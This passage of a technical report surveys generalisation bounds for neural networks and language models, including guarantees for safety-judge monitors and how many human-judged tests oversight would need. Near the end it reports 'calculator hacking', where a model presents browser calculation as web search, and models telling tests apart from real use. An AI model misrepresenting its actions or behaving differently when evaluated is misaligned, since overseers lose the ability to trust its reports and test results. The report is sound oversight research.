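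$$m \approx \frac{2.8 \times 10^{11} \cdot 0.693}{2 \cdot 0.1^2} \approx 10^{13}$$

independent examples, or about 140 for every parameter. With fewer than 97 billion, the bound on the gap is above 100%. Trillions of words of training text don't count as trillions of independent examples, because words in the same document depend on each other. The failure probability hardly matters here. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a billion adds 16 to a numerator of 194 billion.

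### Bounds for a whole class of models

The description-length bound gives each model its own penalty, whereas classical learning theory gives every model in a class the same penalty, based on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension used in the mentor theorems, applied here to labels instead of actions. The resulting bounds are vacuous unless the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension, which for a neural network is usually at least the number of parameters.

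*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of only 72 units already has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images used in the paper.

Even if training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, this effective class is still large enough to fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by randomizing the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned all 50,000 random labels, although its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images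 and 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

This rules out useful bounds that depend only on the architecture, the training method and the number of images. Such a bound must allow for the 90-point gap seen with random labels, so it also allows 90 points for the true labels, where the real gap is 14. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity fail for the same reason. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for these networks it is close to 1.

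Later bounds also used the size of the trained weights, which might distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised noise. But in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. Ten times as many training images cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of about 4.8. The problem was less severe with larger batches. The size of the weights also depends on details that have little to do with accuracy. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) switched from one common training algorithm to another, and a widely used measure of weight size fell from as much as 100,000 to around 0.1, while the test error barely changed.

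All the bounds in this subsection rely on uniform convergence, which means that on almost every data set, the observed error of every model in the class is close to its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this approach can fail. For some tasks, it gives a vacuous bound even with the smallest useful class, which contains only the models that training produces.

In their simplest example, a few coordinates of each input indicate its category, and a very large number of others contain random noise. A linear classifier learns from each training example once, and it classifies an input correctly when its score is positive. The informative coordinates add 4 to the score of every input. The classifier has stored the noise of its training examples, which adds about 32 to the score when it sees a training example again. On a new input the stored noise adds almost nothing, because independent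 noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The score is therefore about 36 on training examples and 4 on new ones, so the classifier gets both right.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a new data set that is exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier's score on each example is now 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets all of them wrong. Every classifier that training produces has such a data set. A uniform convergence bound must be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's error on that data set, which is 100%, and its true error, which is close to zero, so the bound can't be much below 100%.

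The proof doesn't cover training with explicit penalties on large weights, which might avoid the problem. In this example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that is just as accurate and has few enough parameters to have a good bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the original classifier. All the nonvacuous bounds for large image networks described below involve a similar substitution.

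### Bounding a randomised network

Dziugaite and Roy found the first nonvacuous bound for a modern network with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Their smallest single-layer network had 600 hidden units and 471,000 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, storing it takes 15 million bits, and the description-length formula then bounds the gap at about 970%.

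They used a PAC-Bayes bound instead. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It limits the average error of a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes another distribution $P$, called the prior. A simple form of the bound is

$$e(Q) \le \hat{e}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}},$$

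where $\hat{e}(Q)$ is the average training error and $e(Q)$ the average true error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior, and it takes the place of the description length.

This helps when many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, because each weight then takes fewer digits to specify. If any value between 0.2 and 0.5 will do, for example, there is no need to specify 0.3718. A network that works only at one exact setting still needs all the digits.

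Dziugaite and Roy first trained the network in the usual way. They then used gradient descent to minimize the bound, which spread out the weights that mattered little for accuracy. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which is allowed because those don't depend on the data. The divergence was equivalent to 7,400 bits, less than one bit for every 60 parameters.

The bound on the randomised network's error was 16.1%. Its error on test images was 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the original network. For larger networks, with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bound rose to at most 22.3%. For a network trained on random labels it was vacuous, as it should be. Part of the improvement came from a sharper version of the theorem, which accounts for error rates varying less near zero. The square-root form above would have given about 24% instead of 16.1%.

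### Bounding a compressed network

Compressing the network also reduces the description length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to prove an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet. This bound is barely informative, since random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, but earlier bounds were vacuous at this scale.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They let the weights move only within a random low-dimensional subspace, so a short list of coordinates determines them all. They then rounded the coordinates to a small number of shared values, which training also adjusted, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Their MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, about as much as sixty words of English text.

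Almost the same formula applies to each of these networks, but the numbers are very different:

| Network that the bound is about | Description in bits | Gap by the simple formula | Published bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32 bits per parameter | 15 million | 970% | none |
| Randomised version (Dziugaite and Roy) | 7,400 | 22% | 16.1% |
| Compressed network (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*) | 50,000 | 54% | 46% |
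| Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | 3,000 | 13% | 11.6% |

All four rows use MNIST images, but the first two involve sorting them into two categories and the others into ten. Some published bounds are below the simple gap because they use sharper versions of the formula. Each of those refinements makes a difference of a few points, while the choice of network makes a difference of hundreds.

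The bound also depends on the choice of prior. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues proved an error of at most 58.2% for a network that started from random weights. When they started from a network already trained on ImageNet and described only the change, the bound fell to 35.1%. This bound is still valid because the starting network doesn't depend on the CIFAR-10 training examples. For language models, researchers also have to choose what counts as one example, such as a document or a single token.

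Anyone who finds a useless bound in an oversight theorem can make the same choices. For instance, if a developer fine-tunes a large model on human judgements, the bound needs to cover only the change from fine-tuning, which may take far fewer bits to describe than the whole model.

A prior can usefully contain only so much information. Lotfi and colleagues also trained a starting network on part of the CIFAR-10 training set and used the rest to compute the bound. This gave an error bound of 16.6%. On ImageNet, the same method gave 40.9%, compared with 93.5% when starting from random weights. But they found that almost all the learning then happened before the bound applied, so the bound was close to an ordinary test on held-out examples.

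A test on 10,000 held-out images puts the upper limit on the error of Dziugaite and Roy's original network only about half a percentage point above the observed 1.8%. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data. A developer who only wants the error rate of one finished model should therefore use a test set. A bound computed from the training data is mainly useful because it might explain why the model generalises.

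### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson thinks a large network can fit noise but tends to find a solution with a short description if the data allow one. He compares this to fitting a curve with 150 powers of $x$ and a penalty that rises with each power. The curve is straight if the points lie on a line, and it bends only as much as the data require. Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues are consistent with this account. When they shuffled the labels, the networks that fitted them no longer compressed well and the error bounds rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which are built to use patterns among neighbouring pixels, compressed worse and lost their advantage over plain networks.

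Other measures have explained generalization poorly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, and some failed in surprising ways. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization in at least one experimental setting.

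Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no general-purpose measure can be accurate everywhere. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, any estimate of the true error that uses only the training data, the trained model and its class is off by about an eighth or more in nearly half of the combinations of algorithm and task that they consider.

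Knowing the training algorithm doesn't solve this either. One of their examples uses parity rules, where the label depends on whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a learner sees 20 examples and prefers a certain family of about a million rules. If the true rule is in the family, the learner often finds it and never makes a mistake. If it isn't, the learner often still finds a rule in the family that fits all 20 examples, and that rule is wrong on half of all inputs. You can't tell from the training data which case you're in, so a bound that is valid in both has to be loose when the true rule is in the family.

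This doesn't refute Wilson. Naming one of a million rules takes 20 bits, so with 20 examples the description-length formula gives a gap of at least 59%, which is suitably pessimistic. The formula is valid for all data but gives a small number only when a short description fits. Gastpar and colleagues rule out a measure that is tight for every data set without further assumptions. They say their theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose on a particular task, and they acknowledge other interpretations.

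Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the idea that simplicity explains generalization. How simple a single model is depends on the language used to describe it. The derivation above works for any code the developer fixes in advance, even one that gives a very complicated model a one-bit description. The guarantee comes from having few candidates with short descriptions, whether or not those candidates are simple in any ordinary sense. The bound uses the fact that real networks compress well under ordinary codes, but it doesn't explain why they do, which depends on the data and training.

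Zhang and Louis criticise the compression bounds more directly. They split the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues into their terms and found that much of the total came from the compressed network's errors on its training data, and that the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. An uncompressed network usually makes almost no errors on its training data, so they argue that the bounds reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network works.

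The ImageNet result supports them. The compressed network took 46 kilobytes, for which the simple formula gives a gap of about 32 points. More than 60 of the 93.5 points therefore come from mistakes on images the network had trained on. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better, and that it is unclear how far a bound on the compressed network applies to the original. Compression therefore plausibly explains why the original networks generalise, but these bounds prove it only for the compressed versions.

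A developer who wants to certify one particular model can ignore this dispute. The bound is valid whether or not it explains anything, and it applies directly if the deployed network is the compressed or randomised one. The dispute matters more for AISI's hope that theorems could cover models nobody has built yet. The description-length bound needs the trained model's size and training error, neither of which exists until training ends. Learning anything about them beforehand would require an explanation of why training finds compressible models.

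## How tight are the bounds for current language models?

The description-length bound requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed maximum, and language model training satisfies neither condition. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss.

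### Counting documents

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds for language models by treating each document as one independent example. To cap the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with blind guessing, which they call prediction smoothing. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the smoothed probability of a token is

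$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Smoothing keeps every token's probability at or above α/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on a token never exceeds 19 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to it. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but raises the maximum loss, which increases the penalty in the bound because the penalty is proportional to the range of the loss. The researchers can choose α after training, as long as they count it as part of the model's description.

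The bound also depends on the size of the model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and its training set, OpenWebText, has about 8 million documents, or one for every 15 parameters. With ordinary training, the model's bound is 70.76 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.62 bits from guessing tokens uniformly at random.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore trained the model in a compressed form from the start. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. As in the earlier work on image networks, they also used a random low-dimensional subspace, to which they confined the entries of the thin matrices. They called the combination SubLoRA.

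| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The ordinary model's loss of 4.35 bits means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. For the SubLoRA model, the probability is about 1 in 1,500, and the bound guarantees 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The bound therefore proves that the SubLoRA model learned something that carries over to new documents, but the text it writes is mostly ungrammatical, so nobody would want to use it.

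### Counting tokens

OpenWebText has nine billion tokens, over a thousand times its number of documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds that count every token as a data point, even though tokens are not independent.

At each point in a text, the model has an expected loss, averaged over the tokens that the process producing the text could have generated next, and an actual loss on the token that came next. The difference between the two averages zero whatever came before, so a running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings from fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits large deviations of a martingale, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The description-length formula then applies, with $m$ as the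 number of tokens and the result multiplied by the range of the smoothed loss. The researchers also added a small output layer that chooses α separately for each token, which lowers the bound further.

With so many more examples, extreme compression no longer gives the best bound. For GPT-2 small, SubLoRA gives a bound of 10.49 bits per token. LoRA alone gives 7.85, and two other ways of building large matrices from small ones, Kronecker products and Monarch matrices, give 8.03 and 7.65. The best bound, 7.61, comes from training the model normally and then quantising it, or rounding each weight to one of a few values. The quantised model still writes fluent text. Its bound also shows that it has learned more than the frequencies of short token sequences, since the best bound for a model that only stores those frequencies is 10.5.

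Quantisation works on finished models, so Lotfi and colleagues could apply the token-level bound to Meta's LLaMA2 models. They evaluated it on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, for which guessing costs 14.97 bits:

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

(A shorter table in the same paper gives 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the error rates next to that figure are those of the chat version.)

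The largest model predicts best but has the worst bound. If its loss ranges over 20 bits, the description-length penalty accounts for roughly 4 of the bound's 6.14 bits.

The token-level bound also covers less than the document-level one. It limits the model's average loss on next tokens redrawn after contexts from the data set, but not its loss in new contexts. If a training document contains "The capital of France is", the next word will almost certainly be the same on a second draw, so a model that memorised the sentence will have low loss there.

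Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorising is not enough for a nonvacuous bound. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support because they tested only four sizes, and nearly everything about a language model improves with size. The bounds themselves get worse with size, rising from 7.61 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 10.47 for one with 774 million parameters.

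### Do larger models have smaller gaps?

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) try to explain why larger models don't overfit. They consider compute-optimal training, which divides a computing budget between model size and data to minimize loss. This takes about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size.

Their bound uses a new inequality for martingales that takes into account how much the losses actually vary. Let $c$ be the length of the model's description per training token, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens, has $c \approx b \ln 2 \cdot N/D$. The bound on the expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by

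$$c \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{2c} + \text{quantisation gap}.$$

The first term is the description length multiplied by the loss from blind guessing. In the second, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The third is the loss that smoothing adds, and the last is the loss that rounding the weights adds. In the 2024 bound, the whole penalty was proportional to $\sqrt{c}$. Here the largest term is proportional to $c$, which is smaller than $\sqrt{c}$ because $c$ is well below one.

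Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per parameter, and values of about 0.1 for both Σ and the quantisation gap. Then $\ln V$ is about 11, $c$ is about 1/9, and the sum is

$$\frac{11}{9} + \frac{0.1}{3} + \frac{1.4}{3} + 0.1 \approx 1.8 \text{ nats per token}.$$

The observed training loss is around 2 nats, which gives a bound of about 3.8 nats on the expected loss. A bound of 11 nats would be vacuous. The model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7, while the theorem guarantees about 1 in 45.

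As models grow, Σ and the quantisation gap shrink, but together they contribute only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats. The other two terms depend on bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens, so they stay constant if both are fixed.

The researchers computed the bound for the Pythia models, an open family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. They dropped the 12-billion-parameter model, which failed to quantise properly, perhaps because its checkpoint was the only one from the very end of training. The largest model tested therefore has 6.9 billion parameters. This omission matters because part of the argument is that larger models are easier to quantise.

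Finzi and colleagues also argue that $c$ itself should fall with size. They used the decline in a model's loss to estimate how much information training puts into it, and found that this amount grows only with about the square root of the number of parameters. Beyond 20 or 30 billion parameters, the estimate would be lower than the size of the quantised file. But they give no procedure for reconstructing the model from that many bits, so the estimate can't support a rigorous bound.

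*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a valid code. At each training step, a student model generates candidate texts from a shared random seed, and a teacher model trained on real data picks the one the student learns from. Anyone with the seed and the list of picks can repeat the training and recover the student. Each pick takes few bits to record when the teacher and student nearly agree, however many parameters they have.

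For compute-optimal models, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and less as models grow. Using one bit instead of three in the example above reduces the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Better compression achieved this reduction in about a year, and a larger model at fixed precision could not have achieved it.

However, the bound covers only the student, not the teacher. To get a bound from a finished model, a developer has to distil it into a new model and accept any loss of quality. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without writing it out, because the time needed to find the picks grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two models.

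### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Next-token loss is a weak indicator of whether a model solves its task. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead bound the share of new prompts that a model answers correctly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, and the model earns a reward if the answer passes.

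The prompts are the independent examples, but the model's answers are random too, and their distribution changes with the model. The researchers get around this by drawing the random numbers for sampling in advance. Given a prompt and a list of random numbers, each model produces one fixed answer. The numbers don't depend on the model, so they can count as part of the data, and the description-length argument applies again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

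$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $n$ the number of answers sampled for each. Here the description length $C(h)$ covers only the change from fine-tuning.

To make that change small, Zhu, Alur and Kang trained the model in three stages:

1. They gave the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary LoRA adapter and trained it by reinforcement learning. This is the teacher.
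2. They gave a second copy a tiny adapter with 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places, or 3,984 in total. This student wrote answers, and the teacher's predictions provided feedback on every token.
3. They rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

The resulting adapters fit in less than a kilobyte. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers ended up at a single value near zero, which makes the description especially short. The last column below adds the theorem's penalty to a further 2.2 points, because the researchers measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts:

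| Domain | Prompts | $C(h)$ in bits | Total penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This matches the reported bounds, which are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. They are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, which proves that training taught the model something that works on new prompts. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training through a teacher is slower but worth it, because training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning gives bounds that are 15 points worse on average.

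The bound is vacuous for an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same base model, even at rank 1. The teachers' adapters take 14,796 times as many bits as the students' on average. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits, so it would be about 122 times as large, or several hundred percentage points.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports nonvacuous bounds for ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but those bounds treat each token as a data point. With a data set the size of Alpaca (about 52,000 instructions), they still become vacuous when the adapter's rank exceeds 32. Counting tokens doesn't help when a checker gives one verdict for a whole answer.

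The bounds by Zhu, Alur and Kang are tight partly because most of the prompts played no part in training. Each training run used 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64). The researchers can count the rest as well, because the theorem holds however they choose the model. If they counted only the 12,800 prompts from one run, the theorem's penalty for mathematics would be about 52 points. Even with all the prompts counted, an ordinary test is tighter, as with the image networks. Testing on 4,096 unused prompts would give a lower limit about 2 points below the measured accuracy, for both the teacher and the student.

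The theorem also assumes that the base model doesn't depend on the prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, and many of the prompts come from older public collections. If its developers trained it on some of those prompts, the measured accuracy could be too high and the bound would not be strictly valid.

### Judges and preferences

The result closest to oversight concerns models that monitor other models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five safety judges, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that label a response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. Their PAC-Bayes bound limits how often a judge is wrong about new prompts and responses.

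Their adapters are smaller still. The smallest one for an 8-billion-parameter judge has one trainable number in each of 32 layers. Each number takes two bits and a shared scale takes 16, so the whole adapter takes 80 bits. An earlier method stored a separate scale for every layer, and those scales took up 512 of its 576 bits.

Under the simple description-length formula, an 80-bit adapter adds about 21 percentage points to the error bound on the smallest data set (792 labelled examples) and about one point on the largest, BeaverTails (300,567 examples). The published bounds on the error rate for BeaverTails range from 16.9% to 22.6%. They are therefore close to the judges' real error rates, and mostly reflect the judges' mistakes rather than looseness in the mathematics. More flexible LoRA adapters have error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but they take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and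 their bounds are vacuous on every data set.

A tight bound is not necessarily reassuring. A monitor with a guaranteed error rate of 17% could still miss a large share of the unsafe responses, because that rate combines misses with false alarms. Errors are also measured against the human labels, which may be wrong.

No one seems to have computed a bound for a language model trained on human preferences yet. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses how often a model trained on partly wrong preferences picks the better of two new responses. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the number of turns a conversational model needs to finish a task. But the bound contains an unspecified constant and a term for the largest difference that a change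 of tasks could make to any policy. Neither has a known value, so nobody can use the bound to certify a particular model.

### From these models to deployed ones

All of these bounds apply to a particular version of a model and to a particular kind of new data:

| Source | What the bound limits | Which model it covers | What counts as new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, per document | average next-token loss | smoothed SubLoRA models, up to 849 million parameters | independent documents from the same source |
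| Lotfi and colleagues, per token | average next-token loss | smoothed, compressed models, up to 70 billion | another draw of the next token, after the same contexts |
| Finzi and colleagues | average next-token loss | smoothed, quantised models, up to 6.9 billion | another draw of the next token, after the same contexts |
| Qiu and colleagues | average next-token loss | smoothed students, around a billion | another draw of the next token, after the same contexts |
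| Zhu and colleagues | share of correct answers | a 4-billion-parameter model with a tiny adapter | independent prompts from the same source |
| Lamb and colleagues | share of wrong safety labels | judges with tiny adapters, up to 8 billion | independent prompts and responses from an unchanged model |

The bound by Finzi and colleagues on next-token loss depends on the ratio of parameters to tokens, so size alone does not loosen it. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens and stored at 4 bits per parameter, would have a gap of about 2.2 nats if it quantised as well as the smaller models.

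But after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it with human feedback and reinforcement learning before deploying it, and its loss on web text then matters less. Users prefer the chat versions of LLaMA2 for conversation, although these all have worse token-level bounds than the base models. An agent also spends much of its time continuing text that it wrote itself or received from its tools. The token-level theorems don't cover those contexts, because the data set didn't include them.

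The bounds on fine-tuning concern behaviour that users care about, but they are tight only when the update is small. Zhu and colleagues point out that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown such models can keep their performance when fine-tuning changes them by only a few thousand bits. The starting model also has to stay fixed. For the safety judges, even a new system prompt for the monitored model changes the distribution of its responses, so the developer must collect new labelled examples and recompute the bound.

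In the reinforcement learning experiments, a developer could deploy the compressed student instead of the teacher, losing 3–16% of the teacher's accuracy. The guarantee would then cover the model that users get, as long as their prompts resemble those in the data set.

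## How many judged examples would a guarantee about overseen behaviour need?

Zhu and colleagues could base each of their bounds on more than 400,000 prompts because a program graded the answers. In scalable oversight, people have to make the judgements, and each judgement takes time.

The description-length formula gives the number needed. Let $m$ be the number of independently drawn cases that people have judged, and $t$ the largest acceptable gap between the model's error rate on those cases and on new ones. Solving for the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the model gives

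$$C \le \frac{2mt^2 - \ln(1/\delta)}{\ln 2}.$$

All the calculations below use δ = 0.05, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3. A million labels and a gap of 0.1 then allow (20,000 − 3)/0.693, or about 29,000 bits. With a gap of 0.01, the same number of labels allows (200 − 3)/0.693, or 284 bits. With 100,000 labels and a gap of 0.01, everything the model learned from those human judgements would have to fit into (20 − 3)/0.693, or about 24 bits, the size of three letters of plain text.

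Real fine-tuning updates range from far below these limits to far above them. The smallest and largest adapters for safety judges in the table come from the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, and the students are those of Zhu and colleagues:

| Update | Size in bits | Labels for a gap of 0.1 | Labels for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest safety-judge adapter | 80 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| Compressed students | 3,426–7,987 | 120,000–280,000 | 12–28 million |
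| Ordinary LoRA adapters for safety judges | 0.8–28 million | 28–970 million | 2.8–97 billion |

At a gap of 0.01, the 300,567 human labels in BeaverTails allow 82 bits, just enough for the 80-bit adapter. The smallest ordinary adapter would need about 90 times as many labels even for a gap of 0.1. Preference data can also contain fewer independent examples than its size suggests, since ten comparisons of answers to the same prompt, for instance, don't count as ten independent examples.

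### When the model makes almost no training errors

The formula above allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%, where chance has the largest effect. In a million cases, the number of errors typically varies by about 500 if the true rate is 50%, but only by about 10 if it is 0.01%. A bound that accounts for this can be much tighter when errors are rare.

Suppose the fine-tuned model agrees with every training label. A model with true error rate ε does this with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Dividing the failure probability among the possible models, as before, gives

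$$\varepsilon \le \frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The penalty is now proportional to $C/m$ instead of to its square root, much like the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' token-level bound.

To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, a million labels now allow about 14,400 bits, fifty times as many as before, and 100,000 labels allow 1,440 bits instead of 24. A million labels would therefore be enough for updates the size of the compressed students, if those students made no training errors. The smallest ordinary adapter would still need 55 million labels.

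Errors in human labels make this faster rate hard to reach. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even a perfect model disagrees with 10% of the labels. With a million labels and a gap of 0.01, a bound for intermediate error rates allows the model about 750 bits at an observed error rate of 10%, compared with 4,500 at 1%. The model could reach zero training errors by memorising the wrong labels, but recording which 100,000 labels are wrong takes about 469,000 bits.

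### Testing on new cases

Testing the finished model on cases not used in training avoids the limit on description length, because $C$ drops out of the formula. A gap of 0.01 requires 15,000 judged cases and a gap of 0.1 requires 150, regardless of the model's size. Someone with a million labels could guarantee a gap of 0.01 by holding back 1.5% of them.

The test cases can also come from a different source than the training data, as long as they resemble the cases the model will face. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 percentage points higher than the base model's measured accuracy, while the database student's guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points lower than the base model's.

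If the model passes all of $n$ independent tests, the formula for error-free training applies without the $C$ term, so the failure rate $p$ is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. With 95% confidence, therefore,

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a million tests turn up no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million, so a billion actions could still include 3,000 failures. There may be none, but the tests can't show that. To bound the expected number at three in a billion actions, the developer would need a billion tests with no failures. At one minute per judgement, one person working full time would take about eight years to judge a million tests and about 8,000 years to judge a billion.

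Demonstrating even 99.999% reliability takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating such low failure rates precisely takes too many model runs to be practical.

OpenAI has tried tests on this scale, with models as the judges. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each sampled conversation after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and had another model check that reply for misbehaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

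The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release. It was less useful for types that changed little. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a guess that nothing would change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

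Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed. The $3/n$ rule assumes that there are no such differences. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, which is doubtful if it can tell them apart. When Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

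### Testing more than once

The 5% failure probability covers a single test of a single model. Picking a model by its test results weakens the guarantee, just as picking one by its training results does. If 20 models each fail three times in a million actions, and the developer tests each on its own million cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes with no failures.

The correction for this is small if all the models are finished before anyone sees a result. With $k$ candidates, the developer allows each one's limit a probability of $0.05/k$ of being wrong, so the limit becomes $\ln(k/0.05)/n$. The 3 in the rule rises to 6 for 20 candidates and to 16.8 for a million. This works even if all the candidates face the same test cases.

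Reusing the test cases weakens the guarantee more when earlier results influence the next model. Suppose a developer tests a model on the same million cases each time, sees only how many it failed, and then revises it. Each result can carry up to 20 bits of information about the test cases. After 19 results, the next model could depend on 380 bits, which count in the same way as bits of description length. If that model passes every test, the guaranteed upper limit on its failure rate is about 270 in a million instead of 3. The true rate is probably much lower, since few developers could extract that much information from a count. But if the developer trains the model on the failed cases, they become training data, and the full description length of the learned change counts again.

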